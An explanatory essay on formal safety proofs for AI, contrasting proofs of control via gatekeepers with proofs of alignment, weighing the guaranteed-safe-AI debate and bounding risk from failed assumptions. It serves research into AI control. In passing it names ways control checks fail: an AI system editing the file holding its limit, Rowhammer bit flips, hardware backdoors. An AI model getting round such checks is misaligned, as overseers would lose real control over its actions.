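# Safety proofs for AI: whether an unconditional proof is worth pursuing, and why proving control differs from proving alignment

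## What a safety proof is and who has asked for one

A safety proof for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a mathematical demonstration that the system has some precisely stated property, such as never sending a command outside a permitted list. Engineers already prove such properties for a small amount of other software, including operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code. Since the mid-2000s, a number of AI researchers have asked for similar proofs for very capable AI, arguing that testing can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. They have disagreed about what the theorem should state and how far it could be relied on.

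### Proofs that a machine can check

The safety proofs discussed here are formal proofs, which are derivations from stated axioms in which every step follows a fixed rule, so a machine can check them. Finding a formal proof can be very hard, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, but checking one is easy. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point to a checker for the Metamath system that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to its input. This asymmetry matters for AI because a person who distrusts the author of a proof, human or machine, needs to trust only the checker.

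A proof assistant, such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle, is a program in which people, and increasingly AI systems, write such proofs. A small trusted core of the program accepts or rejects each step. In November 2026 a team at Google DeepMind reported a large Lean proof about the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, most of it written by AI agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines covered the mathematics of the protocol, and another 5.3 million linked each instruction of the compiled program to a formal model of the processor. According to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, the project took four weeks and covered only parts of the protocol. The proof contains no claim about the AI agents that wrote it.

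### A proof is only as good as its specification

Before anyone can prove a program correct, someone has to write a specification, which is a precise statement of what "correct" means for that program.

Suppose a programmer wants to verify a sorting program and specifies only that its output must be in order. Formally, if the output is the list *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, then *y*ᵢ ≤ *y*ᵢ₊₁ for every *i* from 1 to *n* − 1. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification on every input, because an empty list has no neighbouring pairs that could be out of order. The proof is correct and takes only a line or two, and any proof assistant would accept it, even though the program is useless.

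The repair is a second clause that requires every item to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. Requiring only the same distinct items would not be enough, because the input 3, 1, 3 could then produce the list 1, 3, which is in order but has lost a 3. With the second clause, the empty list fails on every input except the empty one, and only one sequence of values passes for any given input. The specification still doesn't limit how long the program may take or forbid it from sending a copy of the list elsewhere.

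So the checker verifies that the program satisfies the written property, but not that this property is what the programmer wanted. The specification gap is the difference between the written property and the one people care about. The gap is easy to spot in sorting, because everybody knows what a sorted list looks like.

*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, describes a less obvious case from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption system and proved that an attacker could decrypt messages only by factoring a very large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the whole system much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a text the attacker had chosen. Rabin's formal account of what an attacker can do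 had not included that trick.

### World model and verifier

A sorting program can be judged by its outputs alone, but when a system steers a vehicle or balances a power grid, the safety of an output depends on what happens next. A safety proof for such a system therefore needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to what it does. It also needs a verifier, which checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine a specification, a world model and a verifier.

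An invented example is a delivery robot whose specification is that it never touches a wall. On a dry floor it stops within 1.4 metres. An engineer writes a world model in which stopping may take anything up to 2 metres. For dry floors this is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes every outcome that can happen and possibly some that can't. If the robot brakes early enough for every stopping distance in the model, it will stop in time on a dry floor, even if nobody knows the exact distance. But if the building also has wet floors, on which the robot slides for 2.5 metres, the model leaves out a real outcome. The proof still holds for the model, but the robot can hit a wall on a wet floor.

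A cautious model can also cause designs that are safe in some conditions to fail verification. A robot that begins braking 1.5 metres from the wall is safe on dry floors, but it fails because the model allows for a stopping distance of 2 metres.

Verifiers involve a similar trade-off, between soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it never passes a system that violates the specification in the world model, and complete if it passes every system that satisfies the specification there. By Rice's theorem, no procedure that always finishes can be both sound and complete for any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. When safety is at stake, designers keep soundness and give up completeness, so their verifiers reject some systems that satisfy the specification. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound.

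Dalrymple and colleagues say the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. They say the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and overapproximate them where feasible. It must also handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where the modeller can put a probability on each possibility, and Knightian uncertainty, where the modeller cannot.

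Finally, the verifier should provide a quantitative guarantee. The strongest kind is a formal proof that the system meets the specification on all inputs. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation also counts, as does an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing time grows. That estimate may still be wrong after any finite amount of computing, so "guaranteed" has a broader meaning here than "proved".

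### Proof of control and proof of alignment

A proof of control shows that a system's actions stay within stated limits whatever the system is trying to do. If an AI system sets the dose for a hospital pump, for example, the proof might show that no patient ever receives more than 5 milligrams an hour, whatever number the AI system sends. The usual design adds a gatekeeper, a trusted component that lets an untrusted system's proposed action through only if the action passes a check. The proof is then about the gatekeeper, which can be small and simple, while the AI system remains a black box. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that the AI system supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, so that people could check the proof without knowing whether the system is aligned. "Control" in this sense means only a proved limit on actions, which a pump that delivers no drug at all would also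 meet. It does not mean that the system obeys, that a person can steer it, or that anyone chose the limit well.

A proof of alignment shows that the system is trying to do what people want, or ought to want, it to do. For the pump, it would have to show that the system sets each dose for the sake of the patient's health. Unlike the theorem about the dose limit, this theorem has to refer to the system's objective and to people's wishes, and neither has an agreed mathematical definition. MIRI's post used the older word "friendliness" for roughly this property and judged it much harder to specify than security or safety, because the specification "involves a heavy dose of philosophy".

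### Who has asked for proofs

The demand for a safety proof goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. In a mailing-list comment of September 2005, he said he valued proof because, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He said certainty was not the point, since the axioms themselves might be inconsistent. In October 2008 he wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase. That December he called for a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications".

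Yudkowsky's main concern was self-modification. Suppose an AI system rewrites its own code 10,000 times, and each rewrite carries an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Even if better testing cut the risk per rewrite to 1 in 10,000, that chance would be only 37 per cent. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky said he wanted something like proof to remove this independent chance of failure at each step, not to feel absolutely safe. MIRI interprets him as meaning proofs about the AI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world. By 2013, MIRI's staff were trying to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because so many readers took it for a 100 per cent guarantee.

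Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the idea to a wider audience with the phrase "provably beneficial" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine he proposes has only one objective, to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. The book sketches the theorem he would like to see but does not prove it. Like Yudkowsky, Russell comes close to demanding a proof of alignment.

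In 2023 Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, proposed instead that AI systems write software together with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would run only software that carries such a proof, an idea they take from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A DNA synthesiser or a drone, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety. People would still write the specification, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that the deployed programs would generally be neural networks, whose inner workings they think are too messy to verify. They call their plan the only path to guaranteed safety, but nearly all their examples are limits on what a system can do. In 2024 both wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Russell, the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and thirteen others.

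In the same year, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by David Dalrymple. Bengio joined as scientific director that August. The programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Gatekeepers were still purely hypothetical at that point, as the German magazine t3n observed in *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“*. Nine teams began work on applications. One set out to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Grid operators had avoided the learning method involved because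 it lacked safety guarantees.

ARIA has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning part, for which ARIA had set aside £18 million, because he now expected frontier models to acquire many of the needed abilities by default. ARIA also called off the second round of applications in fields such as energy because, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, events had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Nora Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical advisor. Her new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

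The £18 million has gone to an open-source toolkit meant to let fleets of AI agents write and check formal proofs. Another £22 million funds eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to securing the code on Android devices. In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page still listed an open rolling call for security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team is to attack each verified system. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

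ARIA's stated reasons for the retreat concern the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so they are not evidence that gatekeepers fail technically. But fewer people will now find out whether they do. In cybersecurity, ARIA (2026) offers to pay for "mathematical proof that a system's behaviour is confined to its specification", which is proof of control, mostly for software that AI helps to write. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people will have to audit those carefully. The sorting program's specification and assumptions needed the same kind of audit on a smaller scale.

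Every proof described so far depends on at least a specification and, for any system that acts in the world, a world model. An unconditional proof of safety would rest on no assumption that could turn out to be false. Is such a proof worth pursuing for its own sake, or is a proof worth pursuing only for the risk it removes? And why does it seem feasible to prove limits on what a system can do, when nobody has yet written down the theorem that would say a system pursues the right objective?

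## What it would take for a safety proof to be unconditional

A formal proof starts from axioms, and the axioms of mathematics do not describe any particular machine. A proof about a real machine can therefore show only that the machine is safe if certain things are true. It can depend on five assumptions: that any unproved mathematical conjectures it uses are true, that the specification is right, that the world model is accurate, that the proof and its checker are correct, and that the machine in the proof matches the real one. An unconditional proof could not depend on any of them.

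### Unproved mathematics

Cryptographers called Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme "provably secure", but its security depends on the unproven conjecture that factoring is hard. Luke Muehlhauser pointed out in a 2013 MIRI post on the limits of proof that Rabin had shown only that breaking the scheme is as hard as factoring.

The public key in Rabin's scheme is a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, written as a number, the sender squares it, divides by *n* and transmits the remainder. To decrypt it, the recipient has to find a square root of the remainder, meaning a number below *n* whose square leaves that remainder when divided by *n*. This is easy for someone who knows the two primes. A transmitted number normally has four such roots.

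Suppose an attacker owned a device that found these roots from the public key alone. Take *n* = 77. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and gives the device 23, the remainder after dividing by 77. The four square roots of 23 are 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the device receives the same input whichever one the attacker picked. If it returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, a secret prime. If it returns 32, the same calculation gives 11. If it returns 10 or 67, the attacker learns nothing and tries another number. The same steps work when *n* has hundreds of digits, so breaking the scheme is at least as hard as factoring.

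A proof that factoring is hard would also show that P differs from NP, settling the most famous open question in computer science. Such a proof would still cover only ordinary computers. In 1994 Peter Shor found an efficient factoring method for quantum computers, which would break Rabin's scheme if anyone built a large enough quantum computer.

Designers can choose a design that doesn't depend on the conjecture. In a one-time pad, the sender shifts each letter of the message by a random amount taken from a secret key that is as long as the message and never reused. Even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns only the message's length, because every message of that length fits the transmitted text equally well. But sharing such a long key in advance is inconvenient.

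Many limits on an AI system's actions can be proved without relying on a conjecture. If a hospital pump delivers the smaller of the requested dose and 5 milligrams an hour, elementary arithmetic is enough to prove that it never delivers more than 5. The proof still assumes that the axioms do not contradict one another. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But this is the least worrying assumption, because mathematicians have worked with the standard axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction.

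### The specification

Rivest's attack turns Rabin's proof into a method of breaking the scheme. The attacker doesn't need to build a device that finds square roots, because the legitimate user already has one. In the small example, the attacker sends the user 23 as if it were an encrypted message and obtains the decrypted result. If the result is 32 or 45, the attacker can factor 77 and then read every message encrypted for that user. Rabin's theorem is still true, because it covers only attackers who never see a decryption.

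Muehlhauser gives another case, from 1998, in which Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of RSA encryption by studying the error messages returned after failed attempts. Cryptographers have since adopted stronger definitions of security, which assume the attacker can have other texts of their choice decrypted. These definitions cover Rivest's trick, but nobody can prove that they cover tricks not yet invented. Proving a specification complete would require a second formal statement of everything people care about, and the same doubt would apply to that statement.

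Proving a weaker claim avoids the problem. For example, a proof that a pump never delivers more than 5 milligrams an hour needs no further judgement about anybody's health, though concluding that the patient is safe still does.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a defence of the 2024 position paper, accepts that this gap exists. Ammann replies that most other approaches to AI safety have the same gap, and that many people can at least inspect a written specification. That's a good reason to prefer written specifications, though inspection can only narrow the gap.

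### The world model

Security proofs usually treat a computer as something that only turns inputs into outputs. Muehlhauser notes that attackers can sometimes break an encryption system by statistically analysing the power a computer draws or the radiation it gives off. Because every physical computer draws power and gives off radiation, these proofs depend on an assumption that no physical computer meets.

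Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes, thinks that problems of this kind rule out strong guarantees for AI in the physical world. He argues that proofs will only ever concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of it. Even a good model would need detailed data about the starting state of the relevant parts of the world. He also thinks that success in proving properties of software is weak evidence that the same can be done for physical processes. Engineers had a guarantee that the software on NASA's Perseverance lander would not fail because of bugs in its code, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that the software would survive a short circuit or a defective transistor.

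Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but she answers that the model has to be accurate, not exact, and a sound overapproximation meets that requirement. In an invented example, a battery must stay below 50 degrees during an eight-hour shift. It starts somewhere between 18 and 22 degrees. The engineers can't predict how quickly it will warm up, but they are confident that it never warms by more than 3 degrees an hour. If both bounds hold, its temperature cannot exceed 22 + 8 × 3 = 46 degrees.

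The calculation needs only a range for the starting temperature, so it resolves Dickson's point about initial conditions for systems like this battery. His point about models still applies, because somebody has to justify the figure of 3 degrees an hour. If a faulty cell can heat up faster than that, the battery may pass 50 degrees even though the proof has no errors.

In practice, models often lack a certified limit on their error, which a safety proof would need. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play in a simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, and the designers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot was good enough to beat most human players, but the approximation had no certified limit on its error.

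Ammann considers formal world models best suited to domains with a solid scientific basis and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and unsuited to chatbots. Dickson would probably accept much of that. Their main disagreement is over how much of the danger from AI lies in domains that people can model this well. It is sharpest over whether a DNA synthesis machine could come with a useful proof.

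Engineers can reduce this dependence by using a more cautious model and accepting worse performance, but they cannot remove it.

### The proof and its checker

In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a proof of its security. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that attackers could easily break it, according to Muehlhauser. The proof was only four pages long, but nobody had noticed that it contained an error.

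A proof assistant should catch an error like that. The user then has to trust the checker, the compiler that translated it and the processor that runs it. Processors can be faulty. An arithmetic fault affected between three and five million Intel Pentium chips in 1993, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) recall in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on estimating the chance of unlikely catastrophes.

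People can make this doubt very small by running several checkers, written by different teams, on different makes of processor, because a false proof would have to pass every checker.

### The machine described and the machine deployed

Ord and colleagues also mention a search routine in Java's standard library that contained a bug for nine years. The routine finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle position, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. To find the middle, it added the positions of the two ends and divided by two. Java stored the positions in 32 bits, where the largest number is 2,147,483,647 and anything higher wraps round to a negative number. In a very large list, the ends might be at 1.2 billion and 1.5 billion. Their sum would come out as about −1.6 billion, and the routine would look for an item at a position that does not exist. The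 routine can be proved correct for ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit, but that proof does not apply to 32-bit numbers.

A proof can close this gap by covering the compiled instructions, as the one for Signal's encryption code did. The physical machine is harder to cover. Dickson asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof, with the same wires and transistors and no backdoors or manufacturing defects.

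Ammann proposes using cryptographic authentication to attach the proof to the machine. In a typical arrangement, the developer publishes a short digital fingerprint of the verified program. A chip in the machine computes the fingerprint of the program the machine has loaded and signs the result with a key locked inside the chip. Anyone can then compare the two fingerprints and check the signature.

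This works if nobody can forge the signature and the chip is genuine. But every public-key signature scheme depends on an unproved conjecture that some problem is hard to solve, as Rabin's scheme does. The remedy therefore brings back an assumption that the rest of the proof may have avoided. Ammann also concedes that people would still need to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Inspectors can make tampering less likely, but a proof can use the evidence they provide only as another premise.

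### The appeal to the laws of physics

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that the secure hardware in their plan would make it "provably physically impossible" for a device to violate its specification. They compare the hardware's rules to laws of physics and say a program could no more break them than anyone could build a perpetual-motion machine.

This claim needs three premises:

- The hardware lets the device act only after a successful check.
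- The designers have proved this from a formal model of the hardware.
- The model covers everything that nature allows to happen to the hardware, including every possible attack.

Tegmark and Omohundro are still far from establishing the last premise, as their own list of open problems shows. They still want a way to limit the errors that arise when designers approximate a physical device as a computation. They concede that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware, so they say the device should erase its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. They also describe a chip with a backdoor that opens once a rarely used instruction has slowly charged a hidden capacitor.

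The comparison with physical law has a weakness even when the attacker is only a program. The program is bound by the actual hardware, but the proof is about the designers' description of that hardware, and the two can differ. For example, a program that repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, which it has no permission to change. This fault, known as Rowhammer, cannot happen in the designers' digital model of the memory.

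Omohundro has defended the use of physics with an argument from the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the standard model of particle physics and Einstein's theory of gravity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. Experiments have tested the standard model up to energies of around 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10. If Carroll is right, physicists already know the basic laws that govern every drone and chip, and engineers' models are based on those laws.

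Critics answer that nobody can use those laws to calculate how everyday objects behave. Engineers use local approximations, choose them partly by experiment, and overbuild their designs to suppress effects that the approximations miss. Someone who knew only particle physics and had never seen water freeze could not work out what forms ice takes under pressure. The critics also doubt that physicists would notice if the laws were slightly wrong for complicated materials, because they have no exact predictions to compare with measurements. Other physicists think this underrates the field. They point out that physicists know what each approximation omits and can often check the omission, and that some calculations of material properties use no adjustable parameters.

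Omohundro adds that proofs do not need a full simulation. For example, suppose a weight on a spring has mass *m*, speed *v* and distance *x* from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness *k*. The energy *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*² never changes. Since ½*mv*² cannot be negative, *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of 1 joule, the weight always stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point, and we can prove this without calculating its path. The bound fails if someone pushes the weight, since the push adds energy that the model does not include.

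Ord and colleagues distinguish between a theory and a model. Someone predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth can use an adequate theory of gravity and still be wrong because their model leaves out another planet. Carroll's claim is about the theory, but a safety proof also needs a model of one particular device, with a proven limit on the error at every step from particles up to wires and motors. The critics have the stronger argument on this point, and some people who accept Carroll's claim agree that it does little for formal verification. Even the theory rests on experiments, so a proof that uses it depends on those experiments having found the right laws.

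In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro himself asks only for models of the physical device and proofs of security against a stated class of adversary. That is a reasonable goal, but achieving it would not make harm physically impossible, because an adversary outside the class may still succeed.

### Three grades of guarantee

Dickson objects to the word "guarantee" mainly because engineers get only estimates for physical systems, while advocates of safety proofs seem to promise a failure rate of zero. Ammann calls this a false choice, because the position paper allows three grades of guarantee.

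A yes-or-no proof might show that two subsystems never run at the same time. A sound bound might show that a subsystem has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 15 degrees while it operates. The weakest kind of guarantee is an estimate that converges on a correct bound only as computing time grows.

For example, suppose a program estimates the risk of a power cut by simulating more and more kinds of weather. After a week it puts the risk at 0.1 per cent. Then it simulates a new kind of ice storm, and the estimate jumps to 4 per cent. The convergence proof was correct, but it did not show that the first figure was too low. Ammann acknowledges that cases may be missing, but says the estimate at least becomes steadily more trustworthy with more computing. Convergence alone does not ensure this, since an estimate can get worse before it gets better. A proven rate of convergence would help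 much more, because it would limit the remaining error at each stage.

All three grades depend on the world model and the specification. A sound bound of 1 per cent is as rigorous as a yes-or-no proof, and it often rests on more plausible assumptions. Engineers can more easily defend a model in which the brakes fail at most once in 10,000 uses than one in which they never fail. The bound still covers only the failures that the model includes.

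### How much a proved bound is worth

Let *H* be the event that the system causes harm, and let *A* be the event that all the assumptions hold. Harm can happen either with the assumptions true or with at least one of them false, so

P(*H*) = P(*H* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*H* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Ord and colleagues apply this formula to scientific reports on catastrophic risk, with *A* standing for the soundness of the report's argument. A safety proof supplies a limit on P(*H* given *A*) and nothing else. Since no probability exceeds 1, replacing P(*A*) and P(*H* given not *A*) by 1 can only make the right-hand side larger. The result is

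P(*H*) ≤ P(*H* given *A*) + P(not *A*).

Suppose someone proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if certain assumptions hold, and there is a 1 per cent chance that they don't. The overall chance of harm is then at most 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, or about one in a hundred, which is ten thousand times the figure in the theorem. Proving that harm is impossible under the assumptions would barely lower this bound, whereas halving the chance that an assumption fails would nearly halve it.

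One in a hundred is an upper limit, and the true risk may be far lower, because a false assumption does not always lead to harm. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is much lower than one in a thousand, but still about a thousand times higher than the report's figure. The chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed has to be estimated from evidence outside that argument.

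Runtime monitoring, another part of Ammann's reply to Dickson, helps here. A monitor compares what happens with what the world model predicted, and if the two diverge, the system switches to a more cautious mode. One sceptic, who attended the workshop that drafted the position paper, said monitoring would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That is fair if "guarantee" means certainty, but in the formula the purpose of a monitor is to make harm less likely when an assumption is false. To do that, it has to detect the problem in time, and the cautious mode has to be safe in conditions that nobody modelled. In the battery example, a thermometer could warn of a faulty cell that heats up over an hour, but perhaps not of one that explodes.

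The chance that at least one assumption fails is at most the sum of the chances that each one fails, whether or not the failures are independent. Comparing these chances helps show where more work would be useful. Suppose, for illustration, that the proof relies on no unproved mathematics, and that the chance of error is 0.5 per cent for the world model, 0.29 per cent for the specification, 0.2 per cent for the match with the deployed machine and 0.01 per cent for the proof checker. The chance that at least one fails is then at most 1 per cent, and a perfect checker would lower that bound only to 0.99 per cent.

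Nobody has measured these chances for AI safety proofs. For comparison, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that 0.1 to 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also report that hospital staff get drug doses wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases. A machine-checked proof should have a much lower error rate in its calculations, but there is no reason to expect a similar improvement in its premises, because people choose those much as they do in other technical papers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) draws the same lesson for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where the upper limit that anyone can put on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

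When an argument puts a risk at one in a million, doubt about the argument raises the estimate, because almost any other figure is higher. If the argument had put the risk near 50 per cent, doubt could move the estimate either way.

A second argument can reduce the doubt if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. If two independent safety arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in ten thousand. Two proofs that share a world model and a specification are far from independent. A long record of testing, or a physical limit such as a pump reservoir too small to hold a fatal dose, would reduce the doubt more than a second proof from the same premises.

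### Which kinds of unconditional proof are possible

For a suitably designed system, a safety proof can remove each of several conditions that would limit a weaker guarantee. It can avoid unproved conjectures, apart from the consistency of its axioms. It can cover every input, and it can hold across a range of circumstances, such as every starting temperature between 18 and 22 degrees. A proof about a gatekeeper can also hold regardless of what the AI system is trying to do.

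Any proof about a deployed machine relies on assumptions about the physical world, such as that a chip matches its description, which only observation can support. A proof also cannot show that its specification captures what people mean by safety. Muehlhauser concluded in 2013 that no system can be provably secure or provably safe in the strongest sense, but he thought formal proofs offered more precision than any other method and worked well alongside testing.

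An unconditional proof of safety is therefore impossible for any machine that acts in the world. More capable AI would not change this, although it could find proofs faster and help people look for false assumptions. A theorem that claims less can have a much smaller chance of resting on a false assumption. For example, proving that a pump never exceeds a set dose takes far fewer assumptions than proving a claim about the patient's health.

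## Proving control: verified limits on what a system can do

A proof of control is about the gatekeeper, so it still holds if someone retrains the AI system behind the gatekeeper or replaces that system with one whose goal is to harm people.

### From a proposed action to an executed one

A gatekeeper that checks proofs works in a loop:

1. The untrusted system proposes an action, together with a proof that the action meets the specification according to the world model.
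2. A small trusted program, the checker, goes through the proof step by step.
3. If every step is valid, the gatekeeper passes the action on to the motor, valve or network.
4. If a step is invalid, or no proof arrives before a deadline, the gatekeeper carries out a fallback action that engineers have proved safe in advance.

Simple limits need no proof from the AI system. The hospital pump's gatekeeper only has to compare two numbers, and it falls back to delivering the maximum of 5 milligrams an hour. Proofs become useful when the checker can't easily determine on its own whether an action is safe, for example when the proposed action is to run a new program.

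The guarantee also depends on how engineers install the gatekeeper. The AI system must have no other route to the motor, and it must not be able to change the gatekeeper's code, the stored limit or the sensor readings. If it can edit the file that stores the limit, for example, it can raise the limit to deliver any dose and still pass every check.

### Proof-carrying code

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University worked out how to attach a proof to untrusted code, and called the result proof-carrying code. They wanted to let outsiders run small programs inside an operating system's kernel, the core that has full access to the machine. One such program is a packet filter, which looks at each packet arriving from the network and decides whether an application should receive it. A packet filter runs fastest inside the kernel, but a faulty or malicious one there could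 overwrite anything.

In their scheme, the kernel comes with a published safety policy. A packet filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, and must finish. The filter's author attaches a proof to the machine code and sends both to the kernel. The kernel derives a logical formula from the code, chosen so that if the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. It then checks that the attached proof proves that formula.

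Suppose a filter tests that a packet's length, *n* bytes, is greater than 36 before reading the byte at position 36, counting from 0. The formula for this instruction is "for every *n*, if *n* > 36, then 0 ≤ 36 < *n*", which takes one line to prove. If the author forgets the test, the formula becomes "for every *n*, 0 ≤ 36 < *n*". That is false for a packet of 20 bytes, so no valid proof of it exists and the kernel rejects the filter.

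Tampering with the code on its way to the kernel changes the formula, so the old proof will normally no longer fit. If the altered code comes with a valid proof, it still satisfies the policy, and the kernel can run it regardless of where it came from. But the proof doesn't show that a filter does its job, since one that discards every packet also satisfies the policy.

In Necula and Lee's experiments, checking a filter's proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds. The kernel checked each proof once, then ran the filter at full speed with no further checks. Producing the proofs was the hard part, and Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to do it.

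### A fallback that works in time

A kernel can safely refuse to run a packet filter, but a vehicle keeps moving when a command is blocked, so refusal alone may not keep it safe. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha developed a design for such machines called simplex. It pairs a complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified with a simple backup that can. A small decision module monitors the machine and switches to the backup when necessary. Sha cited the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a backup based on the well-tried control rules of the older 747.

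The decision module must hand control to the backup controller while the machine is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup can avoid every unsafe state, whatever the surroundings do within the limits of the world model. The module may leave the complex controller in charge for one more interval only if the machine will stay out of unsafe states during that interval and will certainly end it in a recoverable state. If the machine starts in a recoverable state, the same reasoning covers every later interval.

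A machine that does nothing can often avoid unsafe states forever, so engineers may also want to prove that it reaches a goal. In a reach-avoid problem, they look for a strategy that brings the machine into a set of target states without passing through an unsafe one, whatever its surroundings do. A standard method works backwards. It starts with the set of target states, adds every safe state from which some action is certain to lead into the set, and repeats this step until no more states qualify.

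For example, a drone must reach its landing pad before its battery runs out. Each move takes it one square and uses one unit of charge in still air, or two in a gust. Working backwards from the pad, we can calculate that the drone needs 2 units to guarantee its return from one square away, and 2*d* units from *d* squares away. Suppose it is five squares away with 13 units left, and the AI system proposes flying one square further out to take a photograph. After that move the drone might have only 11 units, and it would need 12. The gatekeeper blocks the move and sends the drone home, even though the detour would have been fine in still air. With 14 units left, the gatekeeper would have allowed it.

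This calculation takes a great deal of computing for machines with many moving parts. If engineers divide each quantity into 100 possible values, two quantities give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion. Engineers often look instead for a formula that describes a set of recoverable states, and prove that the backup controller keeps the machine within that set.

### A worked example with a vehicle

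A vehicle is driving straight towards a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s. It can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 4 m/s², and a gatekeeper checks it every 0.1 seconds. The AI system driving it requests full acceleration. The fallback is full braking.

If the gatekeeper allows full acceleration, it can't step in again for 0.1 seconds. In that time the vehicle travels 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 metres and reaches 10.2 m/s. To stop from that speed it needs another 10.2² ÷ (2 × 4) = 13.005 metres. The gatekeeper may therefore allow full acceleration only if the obstacle is at least 14.015 metres away. The software has to use this exact figure or round it up, since a threshold of 14.0 metres would leave the vehicle 1.5 centimetres short of the distance it needs to stop.

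More generally, let *v* be the speed, *d* the distance to the obstacle, *a* the acceleration that the AI system requests, *b* the braking rate and *T* the time between checks. The gatekeeper agrees if

*d* ≥ *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*).

The proof relies on the fact that the vehicle can still stop in time whenever *v*² ≤ 2*bd*. While the vehicle brakes, both sides shrink at the same rate, 2*bv*, so the inequality stays true until it stops. While it accelerates, the distance it has covered plus the distance it would need to stop keeps growing, so the inequality is closest to failing at the end of the interval, which the gatekeeper has already checked. The inequality therefore holds throughout, and since *v*² can't be negative, neither can *d*. At worst, the vehicle stops exactly at the obstacle. The proof doesn't depend on the software that chose *a*.

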